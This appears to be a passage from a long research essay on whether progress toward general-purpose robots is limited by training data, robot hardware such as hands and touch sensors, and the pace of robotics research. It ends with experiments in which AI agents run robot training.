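There are two reasons not to take this extrapolation literally. First, averages hide sudden jumps. Dyna's robot never turned the key of a lockbox with up to 100,000 hours of pretraining data, but succeeded 90% of the time with a million. Second, developers also improve their methods. In Generalist's tests, GEN-1 succeeded 99% of the time on average, compared with 64% for GEN-0 and 19% for a model without pretraining on the same tasks. Generalist had roughly doubled its data between GEN-0 and GEN-1, but by the pattern in the table that would add only a few percentage points. Most of the gain probably came from better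 training and from practice on the robot. GEN-1 used only about an hour of robot data for each task. Generalist chose the tasks, which included folding boxes and packing phones, and says that others it tried did not reach 99%.

The company's newest model needs even less data. Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* (August 2026) describes robots that watch one demonstration lasting 3 to 12 seconds and then attempt the task without retraining. They succeeded 59% of the time across ten tasks, such as opening a jar or taking money out of a wallet. After brief training on five minutes of data per task, they succeeded 83% of the time. A demonstration recorded in a simulator also worked as an example for a real robot, although the model had never trained on simulated data. This gets around the sim-to-real gap because the simulation only has to show what to do, and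 the model has already learned about contact from real-world data. The tasks were short and simple, and a 59% success rate is far too low to be useful. But a model that can learn a task from seconds of data makes the lack of recordings for most physical jobs look like a much smaller problem.

Precision is where more data seems to help least. In simulation, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Precision*, trained a robot arm to push a square peg into a square hole and varied the clearance *P* between them. The number of demonstrations *N* needed for a given success rate followed

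log₂ *N* = *m* / (*P* − *c*) + *n*,

where *m*, *n* and *c* are fitted constants. As *P* approaches the limit *c*, which was 2.35 millimeters for this task, *N* grows without bound. For 90% success, the fitted values give about 2,300 demonstrations at a clearance of 10 millimeters, 12,000 at 7 and 300,000 at 5. At 4 millimeters they give 28 million, an extrapolation far beyond the sets of up to a few thousand demonstrations that the team mainly used.

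Real connectors fit far more tightly than that, and people plug them in without millions of attempts. Xu and colleagues found that the limit *c* is a property of the whole system rather than the task. Both a wrist camera and better demonstrations lowered it. For precise work, a company may therefore gain more from a better sensor than from another million hours of data.

Computing power has not been the obstacle. Epoch AI found that, as of August 2025, the largest manipulation models were trained with about 1% of the computing used for the largest AI models in other fields, even counting the language and image models inside them. The largest training effort specific to robots took about 10²³ operations, a five-thousandth of Epoch's estimate for the language model Grok 4. The same companies often build both kinds of model, so Epoch concludes that they could not use more computing effectively,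 probably for lack of data and perhaps because of the hardware. The computers needed to train larger robot models already exist, so progress could be quick if the data becomes available.

### Ten thousand robots for a year

A large fleet would change the supply of data completely. If 10,000 robots each record 10 hours a day for 300 days, they produce

10,000 × 10 × 300 = 30 million hours,

about 110 times GEN-0's data and 30 times Dyna's. At 10,000 hours a week, Generalist would need almost 58 years to collect as much. The fleet would reach Goldberg's 100,000 years of data in about 29 years, or a fleet of 300,000 robots would do it in one.

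How useful those hours are depends on what the robots do. If 99% of the recordings repeat situations that the model has already seen, the fleet adds 300,000 hours of new material, about as much as GEN-0 was trained on. Generalist found that quality and diversity matter more than volume. Ma and colleagues found that additional robot data stopped helping with unfamiliar tasks well before additional human video did, which they attribute to the robot data's repetitive scripts and settings.

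Repeating the same recordings is no substitute for new ones either. *GigaWorld-Policy-0.6* (2026) compared models trained for the same length of time on different amounts of human video, from about 2,000 to 7,800 hours, with the smaller sets repeated. The robots succeeded more often with each increase in new video. In *EgoScale* (2026), models trained on only 1,000 or 2,000 hours improved at first, then stalled or got worse because they had begun to memorize their examples.

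Repetition does have one important use, which is to expose rare failures. A robot that repeats a one-minute task all day and fails once in 1,000 attempts will fail about 180 times a year. A fleet of 10,000 will fail 1.8 million times, and the recordings will include mishaps that a single robot might not meet in decades. But nobody will pay for 10,000 robots to work all day until they are fairly reliable, so the initial data has to come from somewhere else.

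### Would general AI still need the data?

A general AI might need far fewer examples. A million hours of video is about eight times the waking life of a 20-year-old, so a system that learned as efficiently as a person would arguably have enough data today. GEN-1.5 suggests that efficiency improves with broad experience, at least for simple tasks. A general AI could also get more out of existing material. In two weeks, Xiaomi automatically labeled data that people could not realistically have labeled by hand, and a better model might extract usable movements from much of the 35,000 years of video on YouTube. It could also write better simulators, and keep tuning them to measurements such as those in *GAUGE* for longer than most engineers would.

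The first argument against is that somebody has to take the measurements. Reasoning about text cannot reveal how slippery a particular wet glass is, and a video rarely shows how hard the fingers pressed. Wang and colleagues needed instruments and about 1,560 trials to cover 22 simple experiments. A general AI could plan such trials better and learn more from each one, but it could not make the foam spring back any faster. The comparison with a 20-year-old also overstates what video can teach, because a child feels each object and decides what to try next, while a model learning from recordings can do neither.

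The blogger ameliakmichael makes a more practical objection, that progress in robotics has been only weakly tied to progress in the leading AI models. Robot controllers often contain small, openly available models of images and text. Once such a model can recognize the objects on a table, a smarter one doesn't necessarily plan better movements. This was a fair description of systems like π0, but it fits less well now that GPT-6 Astra has improved a trained controller's results by supervising it.

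Both sides can be right, because they are talking about different amounts of data. Broad familiarity with objects takes the most hours, and recordings of people are already supplying it. Robots have to supply a smaller amount of contact experience for each job. GEN-0 got its best results with about 550 hours of data on the task itself. If physical work consisted of 10,000 distinct tasks and each needed that much, the total would be 5.5 million hours, which the fleet of 10,000 robots would record in 55 days. At GEN-1's one hour per task, a fleet would hardly be necessary. The number of tasks is a guess, and skilled trades would need more data per task than box folding does. Still, once thousands of suitable robots exist, collecting the data would probably take months, or perhaps a few years for the most delicate work. The robots would need sensors that measure contact forces, because otherwise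 the recordings would leave those forces out.

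## Are today's robot bodies good enough?

We can judge the robots that companies already sell by how many manual jobs they could do under a perfect controller, one that always found the best movement their motors, grippers, batteries and sensors allowed. According to Scientific American's *Why Humanoid Robots Still Can't Survive in the Real World*, general-purpose robots are rare because machines lack the physical intuition that people get from experience, not because they lack hardware. If so, the capable-bodies milestone is close, and general AI would not have to wait for a better robot.

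A person operating a robot remotely is a useful substitute for a perfect controller, which nobody has. If the person can load a dishwasher with the robot, its body is capable of the task, whatever its own software can do. A failure is harder to interpret because the cause may be a poor camera view or an inexperienced operator rather than the body, so these tests can underestimate what the body can do.

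Verbin and Baroz warn in *Request for Startups* that viewers should assume a humanoid is under remote control unless the company says it is autonomous. The possibility of remote control is a good reason to discount a video as evidence about the robot's software, but it doesn't matter for judging the body.

### A person at the controls

In October 2025 Joanna Stern of the Wall Street Journal tested NEO, 1X's $20,000 home robot, while an operator controlled it through a virtual reality headset. Daring Fireball's *Joanna Stern on the 1X Neo, a Humanoid ‘Robot’ Housekeeper* (2025) quotes her report that the robot took two minutes to fold a shirt and nearly fell over while closing the dishwasher. Loading three glasses and a few dishes took five minutes, according to DroneXL (2025). Fetching a bottle of water took a minute and seven seconds, and Notebookcheck says the refrigerator door was the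 main difficulty.

NEO completed these chores, so its body was capable of them. It was also far slower than a person, and the test can't show how much of that was due to the body and how much to the headset.

Recordings made for training provide similar evidence. Binder points out that operators have done a broad range of light household and tabletop tasks with grippers much simpler than a human hand. The recordings contain few examples of tool use or forceful work, perhaps because the robots can't do it or because researchers have mostly been interested in other things.

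People have done harder jobs by remote control in places where they could not go. Remote manipulators have handled radioactive material since the late 1940s, as Binder notes, and operators have used submersibles to build structures under water. Surgeons also operate through robots. These machines show that a mechanical body can do skilled work, but they are specialized, and people often prepare the work for them. Engineers design undersea equipment with fittings that a machine can connect, and bedside staff change a surgical robot's instruments.

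The operator's skill matters too. Varga and Haidegger (2026), in *Teleoperation Bottlenecks*, had five people use a research version of the da Vinci surgical robot to guide a loop along a bent wire without touching it. Even with a connection delay of less than 20 milliseconds, performance depended heavily on experience. Force feedback generally helped experienced operators, while novices struggled to interpret it. The study was tiny and did not measure workload, but it is a reason not to judge a robot by a beginner's first attempt.

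### Cheap workers, few jobs

Remote operation also gives a reason to doubt that today's robot bodies are good enough. Many people in low-wage countries would operate robots for a few dollars an hour. If a $20,000 robot could do most manual jobs under remote control, companies could hire these operators now, without waiting for AI.

Few companies operate robots remotely despite decades of research, which Varga and Haidegger call the "teleoperation paradox". Verbin and Baroz, who invest in this field, estimate the whole market for remote operation at $890 million, although investors put over $10 billion into robotics in 2025 alone. However, ABI Research's *Teleoperation Minimizes Risk for Physical AI Ventures* mentions workers in the Philippines who operated robots in a Japanese shop, and lists several makers of warehouse robots whose remote staff step in when a machine gets stuck.

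Humanoid companies also employ many operators, but mainly to produce training data. In *How to avoid the teleoperation trap in robotics development*, Rudin (2026) says most of the billions these companies raised in the previous 18 months paid for people to operate robots. Rudin's company, Flexion, develops a rival approach based on simulation, so he has an interest in making remote operation look expensive.

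Delay is the traditional explanation for the puzzle. Varga and Haidegger estimate that a care robot can tolerate a delay of half a second and surgery up to 0.3 seconds, but that precise industrial work needs less than 0.05 seconds. They conclude that a good 5G network can meet these requirements, but long distances add a delay that no network upgrade can remove. A signal in optical fiber travels about 200,000 kilometers per second, so it needs at least 0.056 seconds to cover the 11,200 kilometers between Manila and San Francisco, and the same time to return. That is too slow for a worker in Manila to do the most precise factory jobs in California.

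Varga and Haidegger put more weight on the operator and the controls. Operators struggle to keep track of a distant scene through cameras, and extra cameras can overload them. They usually can't feel what the robot is touching. Verbin and Baroz add that existing interfaces are exhausting to use for an eight-hour shift, and that remote operation would be far more profitable if one person could look after ten or a hundred robots.

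The price of slow work may explain most of the puzzle. NEO rents for $499 a month, or $2.84 an hour if someone operates it for 176 hours a month. Paying the operator $3 an hour brings the total to $5.84. But if the robot works at a fifth of human speed, it needs five hours to do what a person does in one. Those five hours cost about $29, which is more than most American cleaners earn in an hour.

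These obstacles would affect a general AI much less. It could run on a computer near the robot, and it would not get tired or need a headset. If NEO could run for 20 hours a day, the rent would come to 83 cents an hour. Even at a fifth of human speed, the work a person does in an hour would then cost about $4 plus computing. The shortage of remote jobs is therefore good evidence that today's robots are slow and awkward for people to operate, but weak evidence that an AI could not use them profitably. With a better operator, the robot would still lack a sense of touch, and its joints would still wear out.

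### Seventeen thousand touch receptors

Touch is central to the best-known argument against today's humanoids. The roboticist Rodney Brooks made it in September 2025 in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, where he called the belief that humanoids will replace manual workers within decades "pure fantasy thinking". Brooks has built robots for decades, including the Roomba vacuum cleaner. His current company makes wheeled warehouse robots, which compete with humanoids for investors' money.

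He starts with the human hand. Its hairless skin contains about 17,000 touch receptors, with about 1,000 of them in each fingertip. Different nerve endings respond to gentle pressure, skin stretch, or the faint vibrations of an object starting to slip. Muscles and tendons also sense force.

Brooks illustrates their importance with two videos from the laboratory of Roland Johansson, who studies touch at Umeå University in Sweden. In the first, a woman takes a match out of a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, an anesthetic has numbed her fingertips. She repeatedly fails to pick up a match, fumbles to turn it the right way round, and takes four times as long.

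When Brooks was writing, Figure and Tesla planned to teach their robots with video of people at work, which contains no record of touch. Supporters of this approach point to speech recognition, image recognition and language models, which all improved enormously once developers trained large networks on large amounts of data. Brooks replies that in each case people already knew how to capture the right data. Speech recognition, for instance, built on the work of telephone engineers who had worked out which parts of a sound listeners need. Nobody has developed a comparable way to record, store and play back touch. Brooks therefore thinks profitable humanoids with even minimal dexterity are more than ten years away.

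Brooks cited the challenges set by Benjie Holson, a colleague at his company, to show what humanoids could not do. Robots soon completed nearly all of them, many without force sensors, which seriously weakens the idea that such tasks require touch. Another of Brooks's examples holds up better. People can reach into a bag pocket they can't see, recognize several objects by feel and pull out the right one. Even a perfect controller could not do that with only a camera and a gripper that senses nothing.

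Brooks also objects to legs. Humanoids keep their balance with powerful motors, which can swing the legs hard when the robot falls. He advises people to stay at least three meters away from a full-size robot while it is walking. Videos of small humanoids give a false sense of safety, because a robot twice as tall, with the same proportions, has eight times the mass. Brooks concludes that the energy also increases eightfold, but for a fall the result is worse. The energy released is

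*E* = *mgh*,

where *m* is the mass, *g* is the acceleration due to gravity and *h* is the height of the center of mass. Since the height doubles too, the energy increases sixteenfold.

A member of the team behind Digit, a walking warehouse robot, replied in the comments that a version able to leave its fenced area and work safely near people was 24 months away, and called this estimate conservative. Brooks was skeptical. The danger mainly rules out homes, hospitals and other places where people and robots would share space. A factory can fence the robot in or give it wheels, and Brooks expects many future "humanoids" to have wheels and two-fingered grippers.

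### The hands of 2026

Brooks wrote that nobody had made jointed fingers strong and durable enough for real industrial use. The hands that companies showed in Shanghai in July 2026 come closer, at least in their specifications. A human hand has about 20 to 22 functional degrees of freedom (independent directions of movement), according to Gasgoo's *Dextrous Hands* (2026). The Linker Hand O30 has 20, weighs 740 grams and can carry 30 kilograms. The Pantheon Hand 20 weighs only 290 grams because its motors are outside the hand and move it by pulling cables. It grips with a force of 500 newtons, roughly as hard as an average man.

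Touch has improved too, but from a much lower level. The XHAND 1 PRO has 18 sensors across the whole hand and can detect a force of 0.01 newtons, about the weight of a one-gram object. Unitree's Dex5-1 has 94 sensors, and the palm of the OmniHand 3 Ultra-M has more than 300 sensing points. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, though the comparison is a little unfair because some robot fingertips contain a camera that records how a soft surface deforms, so one sensor can measure many points at once.

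The figures come from the manufacturers, and each record belongs to a different hand. The hard part is combining these abilities in one hand. *How Atlas' Four Finger Robot Hand Gets Superhuman Grip and Control* (Dave Lee, 2026) quotes Alberto Rodriguez of Boston Dynamics telling the magazine IEEE Spectrum that hands are "a ruthless design trade-off". The magazine adds that fitting everything into a human-sized hand makes it very fragile, very expensive or both, and that such hands are currently good only for research and demonstrations. *Robot Hands Are Getting Better* also concludes that a truly general-purpose robot will need much better hands, especially for using tools and handling long or thin objects.

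Boston Dynamics has put durability first in its humanoid, Atlas. The company says the hand has to survive lifting heavy objects, hitting a table and even a fall. One version had seven degrees of freedom, and the engineers told Popular Science's *Robot hands are becoming more human* that complex manipulation needs at least three fingers. In October 2026 the company presented a hand with four fingers and 13 degrees of freedom. Губайловский reports in *Компания Boston Dynamics показала новую конструкцию руки робота-гуманоида* that the designers left out the little finger to keep the hand simple, reliable and suitable for mass production. 김 (2026) reports in *드릴로 구멍 뚫고 너트 조이고… 현대차 '아틀라스' 손의 진화* that the hand is close to human size and can drill holes in wood and tighten nuts with its fingertips.

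Robots can also use ordinary hand tools now. At the Beijing robot games in August 2026, the winning pair of hands picked up a screwdriver and fastened 18 screws in under five minutes, according to People's Daily Online's *Getting a grip* (2026). That averages less than 17 seconds per screw, which is slow for an assembly line but quick enough for many repairs.

A robot's strength is mostly a design choice. NEO could not crack a walnut, apparently because 1X made it gentle enough for a home. Atlas squatted, lifted a mini-fridge and carried it to an engineer. Rodriguez, Rozen-Levy and Kamidi, who work on Atlas, say a person would struggle with that lift. Machines that don't need to move around can lift even more, and the largest industrial arms can lift 2,300 kilograms.

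### Flat batteries and worn joints

A remote-control demonstration lasts minutes or hours, so it can't show whether a robot's body would survive a year of work. Lee made this point in his debate with Cotra. He thinks there is a big gap between a million-dollar prototype that runs for an hour or two and needs repairs after a few days, and a human body that can work for decades. If an elbow motor wears out every week and the robot has to go back to the factory, it is commercially useless, however skillful it is.

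Batteries are the easier part of this problem. NEO runs for four hours on a charge, according to ZDNET's *That $20,000 viral humanoid home robot?*. To work 20 hours a day, it would have to recharge in 48 minutes each time. A factory could instead swap the batteries or plug the robot into the wall, but both are inconvenient on a roof or in a crawl space.

Wear is harder to avoid. The specifications iFixit lists for NEO give a life of 2 million load cycles in normal use, or 100,000 at three times the normal load, with replacement in one day. A robot that went through one cycle every ten seconds for 20 hours a day would complete 7,200 cycles a day. It would reach its limit after about nine months at the normal load, or two weeks at three times that load. Nine months may be acceptable for a $20,000 machine if the replacement parts are cheap, but two weeks would rule out most heavy work.

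Lee also cites Starship, whose delivery robots are little more than boxes on wheels. When he visited a university that used them, they worked well and seemed about to spread everywhere. Six years later the company was much larger, but the robots were still not everywhere. Lee suspects that reliability, repairs and thin profit margins slowed their spread. Humanoids have many more joints to maintain. Still, he accepts that cheap, reliable humanoids with poor hands could do most tasks, perhaps after people redesigned machines to have bigger knobs.

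### Working with hooks

Much of Binder's reply to Brooks concerns redesign. Binder agrees that robot hands are no match for human hands but thinks this is largely irrelevant, because people can do so much with worse ones. Binder's main example is the split-hook prosthesis, two rigid fingers that the wearer opens and closes with a cable. It provides essentially no sense of touch, yet amputees farm and weld with it. People can also do a lot with numb fingers. Those whose fingertips have been anesthetized grip harder and fumble quick movements, but they can hold a full glass without spilling it. Some people with permanent numbness learn to guide their hands by sight.

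These examples suggest that intelligence can make up for a poor body, but they have limits. People with numb fingertips still have feeling in the rest of the hand and can sense the force in their muscles, which many robots can't. The woman with the matches also took four times as long to light one. Binder could cite her as proof that the job is possible without touch, but her slowness could also support Brooks's view that touch matters.

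A machine can also work without hands if a tool, such as a screwdriver or welding torch, is attached to its arm. Factories already use automatic screwdriving stations that detect a badly started screw from the turning force. A person at these stations usually only feeds in the parts, and a simple gripper could plausibly take over that job.

Companies can redesign the objects too. Pins can guide two parts into place, so that a robot doesn't have to line them up by feel. If a manufacturer builds a machine from modules, a repair robot can pull out the faulty one and take it to a well-lit bench, much as aircraft mechanics and data-center technicians do now. Construction firms can have whole power rooms assembled and tested in a factory, then delivered to the site.

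Brooks disagrees with this less than his title suggests. When a reader mentioned a woman born without a sense of touch who works as a law clerk, he replied that people without arms also live great lives but can't do factory jobs unless someone restructures the work. He is criticizing humanoid companies' promise that no restructuring will be necessary, while Binder's argument relies on restructuring. Both could be right, since today's robots may do poorly in jobs designed for human hands and well in jobs redesigned for machines. Redesign is quickest in a new factory and would take much longer for the pipes and wiring of every existing house.

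### What an industrial economy needs done

Binder has also estimated how much work requires hands. The estimate is for an economy that produces only what it needs to expand, such as robots, computer chips, machinery, power plants and the materials for them.

He starts with US input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. He replaces human labor with the robots and chips that would do the same work, then calculates which industries would be left in an economy that puts everything into growth. Heavy industry dominates, while restaurants, schools and most other services almost disappear. He uses the O*NET database to break the remaining occupations into activities, weights these by the number of people who perform them, and sorts them by what a machine would need to do them. He then divides the manual work by where it takes place. The table combines the two steps.

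| Type of work | Share of the total |
|---|---|
| Unnecessary, or possible remotely | about 53% |
| Operating vehicles, cranes and other machines | 6% |
| Perception, such as reading instruments and inspecting parts | 8% |
| Manual work in factories | about 16.5% |
| Manual work in the field, such as construction | about 10.5% |
| Manual maintenance and repair | about 6% |

On these figures, only a third of the work needs hands or something like them, and half of that is in factories. Binder thinks existing hardware could do most of that factory work. Industrial arms are already strong and precise, but planning their motions costs several times as much as the arm. An AI that could plan the motions itself would remove most of that cost.

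The case that today's robot bodies are good enough is weaker for field work. Machines already do most of the digging and lifting on a building site, but people still lay pipe in trenches, tie steel reinforcing bars and bolt beams together. No robot on the market does all this. Binder argues that nobody had a reason to build one without a controller capable of running it, and that combining an arm with a digger or a boom lift would be ordinary engineering. That sounds reasonable, but he did not check it task by task.

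Repair is the hardest category, because every breakdown is different and the broken part is often difficult to reach. Binder is fairly optimistic that roughly humanoid robots could do most of it, but makes two exceptions. The first is routing cables and other floppy things. Machines can cut, strip and crimp wires, but none can lay out a complete wiring harness for a car or an appliance. The second is work done by feel, such as fastening a connector behind a flange or a bolt inside a cabinet. Binder guesses that if companies had to automate everything today, they would fail at a few percent of tasks.

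Those few percent may not hold back the rest. Binder calculates that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow twentyfold before it needed more workers, because automation would free people from the other 19. But the freed workers also have to be where the remaining work is. Lee gives the example of a mine in Chile that needs a person on site for the last 1% of the work. The same goes for thousands of other sites.

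The breakdown also relies on judgment to sort tasks into categories, and its input-output tables date from 2017. The estimate leaves out much of the physical work people do now, including cooking, cleaning and caring for the sick, so it is a poor guide to when robots will do most physical work, even if it is right about heavy industry. A note introducing Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), a podcast interview with Binder, says that Binder's analyses show very fast industrial growth is possible but give very little indication of how likely it is.

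Much of Binder's argument is also about robots that engineers could build but companies can't yet buy. He expects engineers to work out the missing designs, with general AI's help, during the several years it would take to build enough robots anyway, so the design work would add little delay. That is plausible for a digger with arms, since diggers and robot arms already exist. It is less certain for a robot that can find a connector by touch behind a panel, which is the kind of work Binder expects to take longest to automate.

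## How much could general AI speed up robotics research?

A robot that can find a connector by touch will probably need better sensors than companies sell today. Amodei's forecast covers the design of robots as well as their control. A general AI could by definition do all the reading, calculation, drawing and programming needed to develop such sensors, but it would still have to wait while somebody built and tested them.

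### Thinking, building and testing

Suppose that one round of research on a robot hand takes ten weeks: six to analyze the last result and design the next version, three to build a prototype and one to test it. If thinking takes up a share *f* of the time and becomes *s* times faster, the whole round becomes faster by a factor of

*S* = 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f* / *s*).

If a round of robotics research takes ten weeks, with six spent thinking and four spent building and testing, thinking ten times faster makes the round 2.2 times faster. Even instant thinking makes it only 2.5 times faster, because building and testing still take four weeks. Engineers call this limit Amdahl's law.

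The answer depends heavily on *f*. Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, supposes that AI could address 30% of what slows down commercial aviation, which limits the speed-up to about 1.4 times. But his bottlenecks include retraining pilots and replacing fleets, so they cover much more than research. Waiting for experiments is a problem even in software. In Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, most of the AI researchers interviewed said the time their experiments take to run would be the main limit on faster progress.

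Amdahl's law assumes that the AI goes through the same rounds as people would, only faster, but it could also need fewer rounds. It can compare several prototypes in each round, and with a good simulator it can discard bad designs before anyone builds them. The table shows a hypothetical project that takes human researchers 20 rounds. It assumes that parallel prototypes halve the number of rounds and that simulation halves it again.

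| Method | Weeks per round | Rounds | Total weeks | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human researchers | 10 | 20 | 200 | – |
| Instant thinking | 4 | 20 | 80 | 2.5 |
| Parallel prototypes as well | 4 | 10 | 40 | 5 |
| Better simulation as well | 4 | 5 | 20 | 10 |

Parallel prototypes help most when the researcher already knows the options, such as five ways to space the magnets in a joint. They help less when each idea comes from the result of the previous test. Some tests take a long time however clever the researcher is. If the project ends with a 26-week endurance test, it takes 226 weeks at the human pace and 46 at the fastest pace in the table, so the speed-up falls from 10 to about 5. Engineers can shorten such tests by overloading the part. According to its specifications, NEO wears out 20 times sooner at triple the load. But a part may fail differently under a heavy load than in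 normal use.

*Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, from the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues more broadly that thought can replace experiments. A better thinker may notice that old data contain the answer, find a quicker test, or build a device that works whichever theory is right. People already do some of this. Designers of space probes work hard to get everything right before launch, while software developers try things constantly because they lose little when something fails.

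The Human Genome Project is a less encouraging example than it looks. Scientists expected it to take 15 years and finished two years early, after improved methods let them map most of the genome in the last two years. But it took them 11 years to remove that bottleneck. A general AI might find the improved methods much sooner, though it would still need to build and test the equipment.

### New muscles and touch sensors

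Inference Magazine's essay *And then we get the robots* asks which robotics problems an AI could solve by intelligence alone, and gives designing better learning algorithms as one example. An automated researcher can test on a computer whether it has built a better AI researcher, but it needs trials on real machines to test whether it has found a better way to train robots. Failures in those trials also cost more than a wrong answer to a math problem.

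The essay then argues that even with ideal software, robots couldn't do everything people do, because their hands are too weak and feel too little. The point about touch still holds, but the one about strength is out of date. The essay cites an advanced hand from the British company Shadow Robot that could carry 4 kilograms, far less than the strongest hands of 2026 can carry.

The essay cites ARIA, a British government agency that funds ambitious research, as evidence of what better hardware would take. The agency's Robot Dexterity programme has £94 million and has funded 26 projects, according to ARIA's *Robot Dexterity* page. One group has made a material that conducts electricity in proportion to the force on it. Others detect touch through changes in voltage or in a magnetic field. Several teams are developing artificial muscles, because electric motors work poorly when very small and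 produce little turning force for their weight. Others are trying to use fewer gearboxes, for example by transmitting movement with magnets or by using clutches that let several joints share one gearbox.

One artificial muscle contracts like a real one, but only at a very high voltage. An AI could propose changes to the material and predict their effects, but somebody would still have to make samples and measure them, partly because the AI's predictions depend on such measurements. A computer could also work out a good layout for the sensors on a fingertip, but it could predict only imperfectly whether the skin would survive a month of hard use. Inference Magazine concludes that very good AI would greatly reduce the number of rounds of making and testing but not eliminate them. The size of the reduction depends on how accurate simulations can become.

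The programme has produced some results since then. In ARIA's *Smarter Robot Bodies, one year on*, Artimus Robotics reports a tenfold increase in the force its artificial muscles produce for their weight. The muscles combine electrostatic and hydraulic forces, and the company has used them to build a first robot hand or similar manipulator. DZP Technologies has tested several touch sensors in the laboratory and will give them to users next. Vsim's simulator can train a robot in minutes on a task that used to take hours. Touchlab has fitted touch-sensitive fingertips to a Shadow hand, as shown in ARIA's *Giving robot hands a sense of slip* (2026). ARIA lists one project, on pneumatic muscles, as closed.

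A tenfold improvement in about a year is impressive, but Artimus did not give the starting point, so the figure doesn't show how its muscles compare with a good motor. The remaining work looks slow. The University of Bristol, which is developing the hand with Artimus, planned three years of work to get it ready for other researchers to evaluate. The Bristol team has used a simulated finger to refine the design before building hardware, but making the muscles still involves time-consuming steps, and Artimus is getting outside help with them. In late 2026 ARIA was still looking for a partner to help teams turn their components into complete, reliable systems, with a contract due to start in 2027 and last at least two years.

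If thinking made up 60% of the three-year project planned at Bristol, a general AI that thought instantly could cut the project to 14 months. If thinking made up only 30%, which seems more likely for work on new materials, the project would still take 25 months. Fewer rounds would shorten the project in both cases.

### How fast does robot technology improve?

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, researchers at Forethought, compare the normal pace of progress in AI and robotics. AI algorithms double in efficiency every year or less, so developers need half as much computing for the same result. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that robot technology doubles perhaps every one to four years. On these figures, robotics could be improving almost as fast as AI or at about a quarter of the speed.

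The estimate for robots draws on Goldman Sachs' *The global market for humanoid robots could reach $38 billion by 2035* (2024). The bank reported that the cost of making a humanoid had fallen by 40% in a year, from between $50,000 and $250,000 to between $30,000 and $150,000. At that rate, the cost halves every

ln 2 / −ln(1 − 0.4) = 1.4 years.

Its analysts had expected the cost to fall by 15% to 20% a year, which would halve it every three to four years. Together, the two rates give roughly Davidson and Hadshar's range.

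This fall in cost is weak support for a forecast about research. It covers one year, and Goldman Sachs attributes it partly to cheaper components and a wider choice of suppliers. It also measures only cost. A robot that costs half as much is worth buying for more jobs, but it is no better at plugging in a cable. If the range of doubling times is right and general AI made all of this progress 2.5 times faster, the doubling time would fall to between 5 and 19 months.

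### Robot trials without people

Before 2025, language models mostly helped with single steps of robotics research. Eureka, for example, wrote reward functions, the formulas that score a robot's behavior while it learns by trial and error. *ENPIRE* (Xiao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) points out that such systems improved their work in simulation, where thousands of attempts could take a minute, and used real robots only for the final result or to gather data.

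In 2026 AI agents began to run more of the research process. *Agent-Driven Autonomous Reinforcement Learning Research* (2026) describes a coding agent that managed research on a simulated walking robot across four graphics processors and fixed problems with the simulator. Real robots are harder because someone has to tidy up after each attempt. *When Bits Hit Atoms*, an essay on the physical limits to AI, points out that the real world has no reset command. Xiao and colleagues, from NVIDIA, Carnegie Mellon and Berkeley, had their agents write a reset routine for real robots.

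People first set safety limits and supplied a few minutes of successful and failed attempts. With human feedback, the AI agents wrote programs that returned objects to their starting positions and checked whether each attempt had succeeded. The agents then worked unattended, reading papers, changing the training code, running trials on two-armed robots and studying the failures. According to Techzine's *AI agents take over robot training at Nvidia*, the researchers mainly reviewed what the agents had produced overnight.

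The agents reached 99% success on tasks such as inserting pins into 4-millimeter holes and cutting a zip tie, but the robot had up to eight tries at each task. If the tries were independent, a 44% success rate per try would be enough to produce that result. All three agents tested could push a T-shaped block into position in simulation, but two failed with a real robot, where friction and the arm's behavior varied from trial to trial.

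The experiment is also one of the few to measure how much working in parallel speeds up research. Going from one robot and one agent to eight of each cut the time to solve the block task from about five hours to two, and the time for the pins from more than an hour and a half to about 40 minutes. Eight times as many robots and agents made the research only about 2.5 times faster. If Amdahl's law describes the block task, even an unlimited number of robots would make it just 3.2 times faster. The agents in larger teams spent more time reading one another's work while the robots stood idle, so a general AI that thought faster would waste less robot time.

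*SEAR* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested more carefully whether agents learn anything that lasts. Three models had up to 12 hours per task to practice on a two-armed robot and write a program for it. A person then set up ten new scenes to test the programs. Counting partial credit, Claude Fable 5.1's programs averaged 70%, GPT-6 Astra's 41% and Claude Opus 5's 36%.

Practice could end early after ten successes in a row. Six runs managed this, but only one of the resulting programs then succeeded in all ten new scenes, and two succeeded in just four. The agents reset the practice scenes themselves and rarely created difficult ones. When Opus practiced pushing the block, only 10 of its 64 starting positions required a turn of more than 90 degrees, compared with 6 of the 10 that a person set up. The agents also turned single mishaps into permanent rules. Fable decided that the arm could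 reach no further than 0.49 meters, although it could have reached 0.56 by tilting the gripper. Practice also wore through the gripper's pads.

Agents can also work for weeks and make little progress. In *What Stops Recursive Self-Improvement in Robotics?* (Wang, 2026), agents rewrote a simulated kitchen robot's software for 123 rounds. They made one real discovery early on. When the robot could not see the condiments it was supposed to move, they found a planning model, debugged it and taught the robot to look around. But the robot never put the condiments on the top shelf of the fridge. Its vision software could find shelves but could not interpret the word "top", and the agents tried to make up for this with about 3,000 lines of geometric rules. They later installed models better suited to the problem, but the robot never used them.

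Wang blames the agents' ability less than the tests, the system's memory and the limits on what the agents could change. Researchers had to repair the testing system about twice for every improvement it accepted. That is a serious problem for today's agents but a smaller one for general AI, because test software can be repaired remotely. Replacing gripper pads requires physical work, though a robot might learn to do it.

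There is less evidence on the design of robot bodies. *Large Language Models for Model-Based Robot Design* (2026) describes earlier systems, such as RoboMorph, in which a language model proposes bodies and the system evaluates them using learned controllers. Wang and Gao (2026) built a physical prototype in *Task2Hand*. A person described what a robot hand should do and pointed out functional problems, and a coding agent wrote all the models, checks and search programs. This is good evidence that AI can take over much of the thinking in a design project, but one hand is little evidence of how many prototypes a durable commercial design would need.

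### If today's parts are good enough

Binder's argument avoids most of these delays because it assumes no new technology. He argues that an economy that can manufacture its own workers grows by building more of them, even if research is slow. Goldman Sachs lends this some support, since in 2024 it already considered cameras, motors, force sensors, gears and batteries mostly ready for commercial use and saw larger gaps in the software for manipulation. Companies could then build robots from existing parts and replace the hands when better ones became available.

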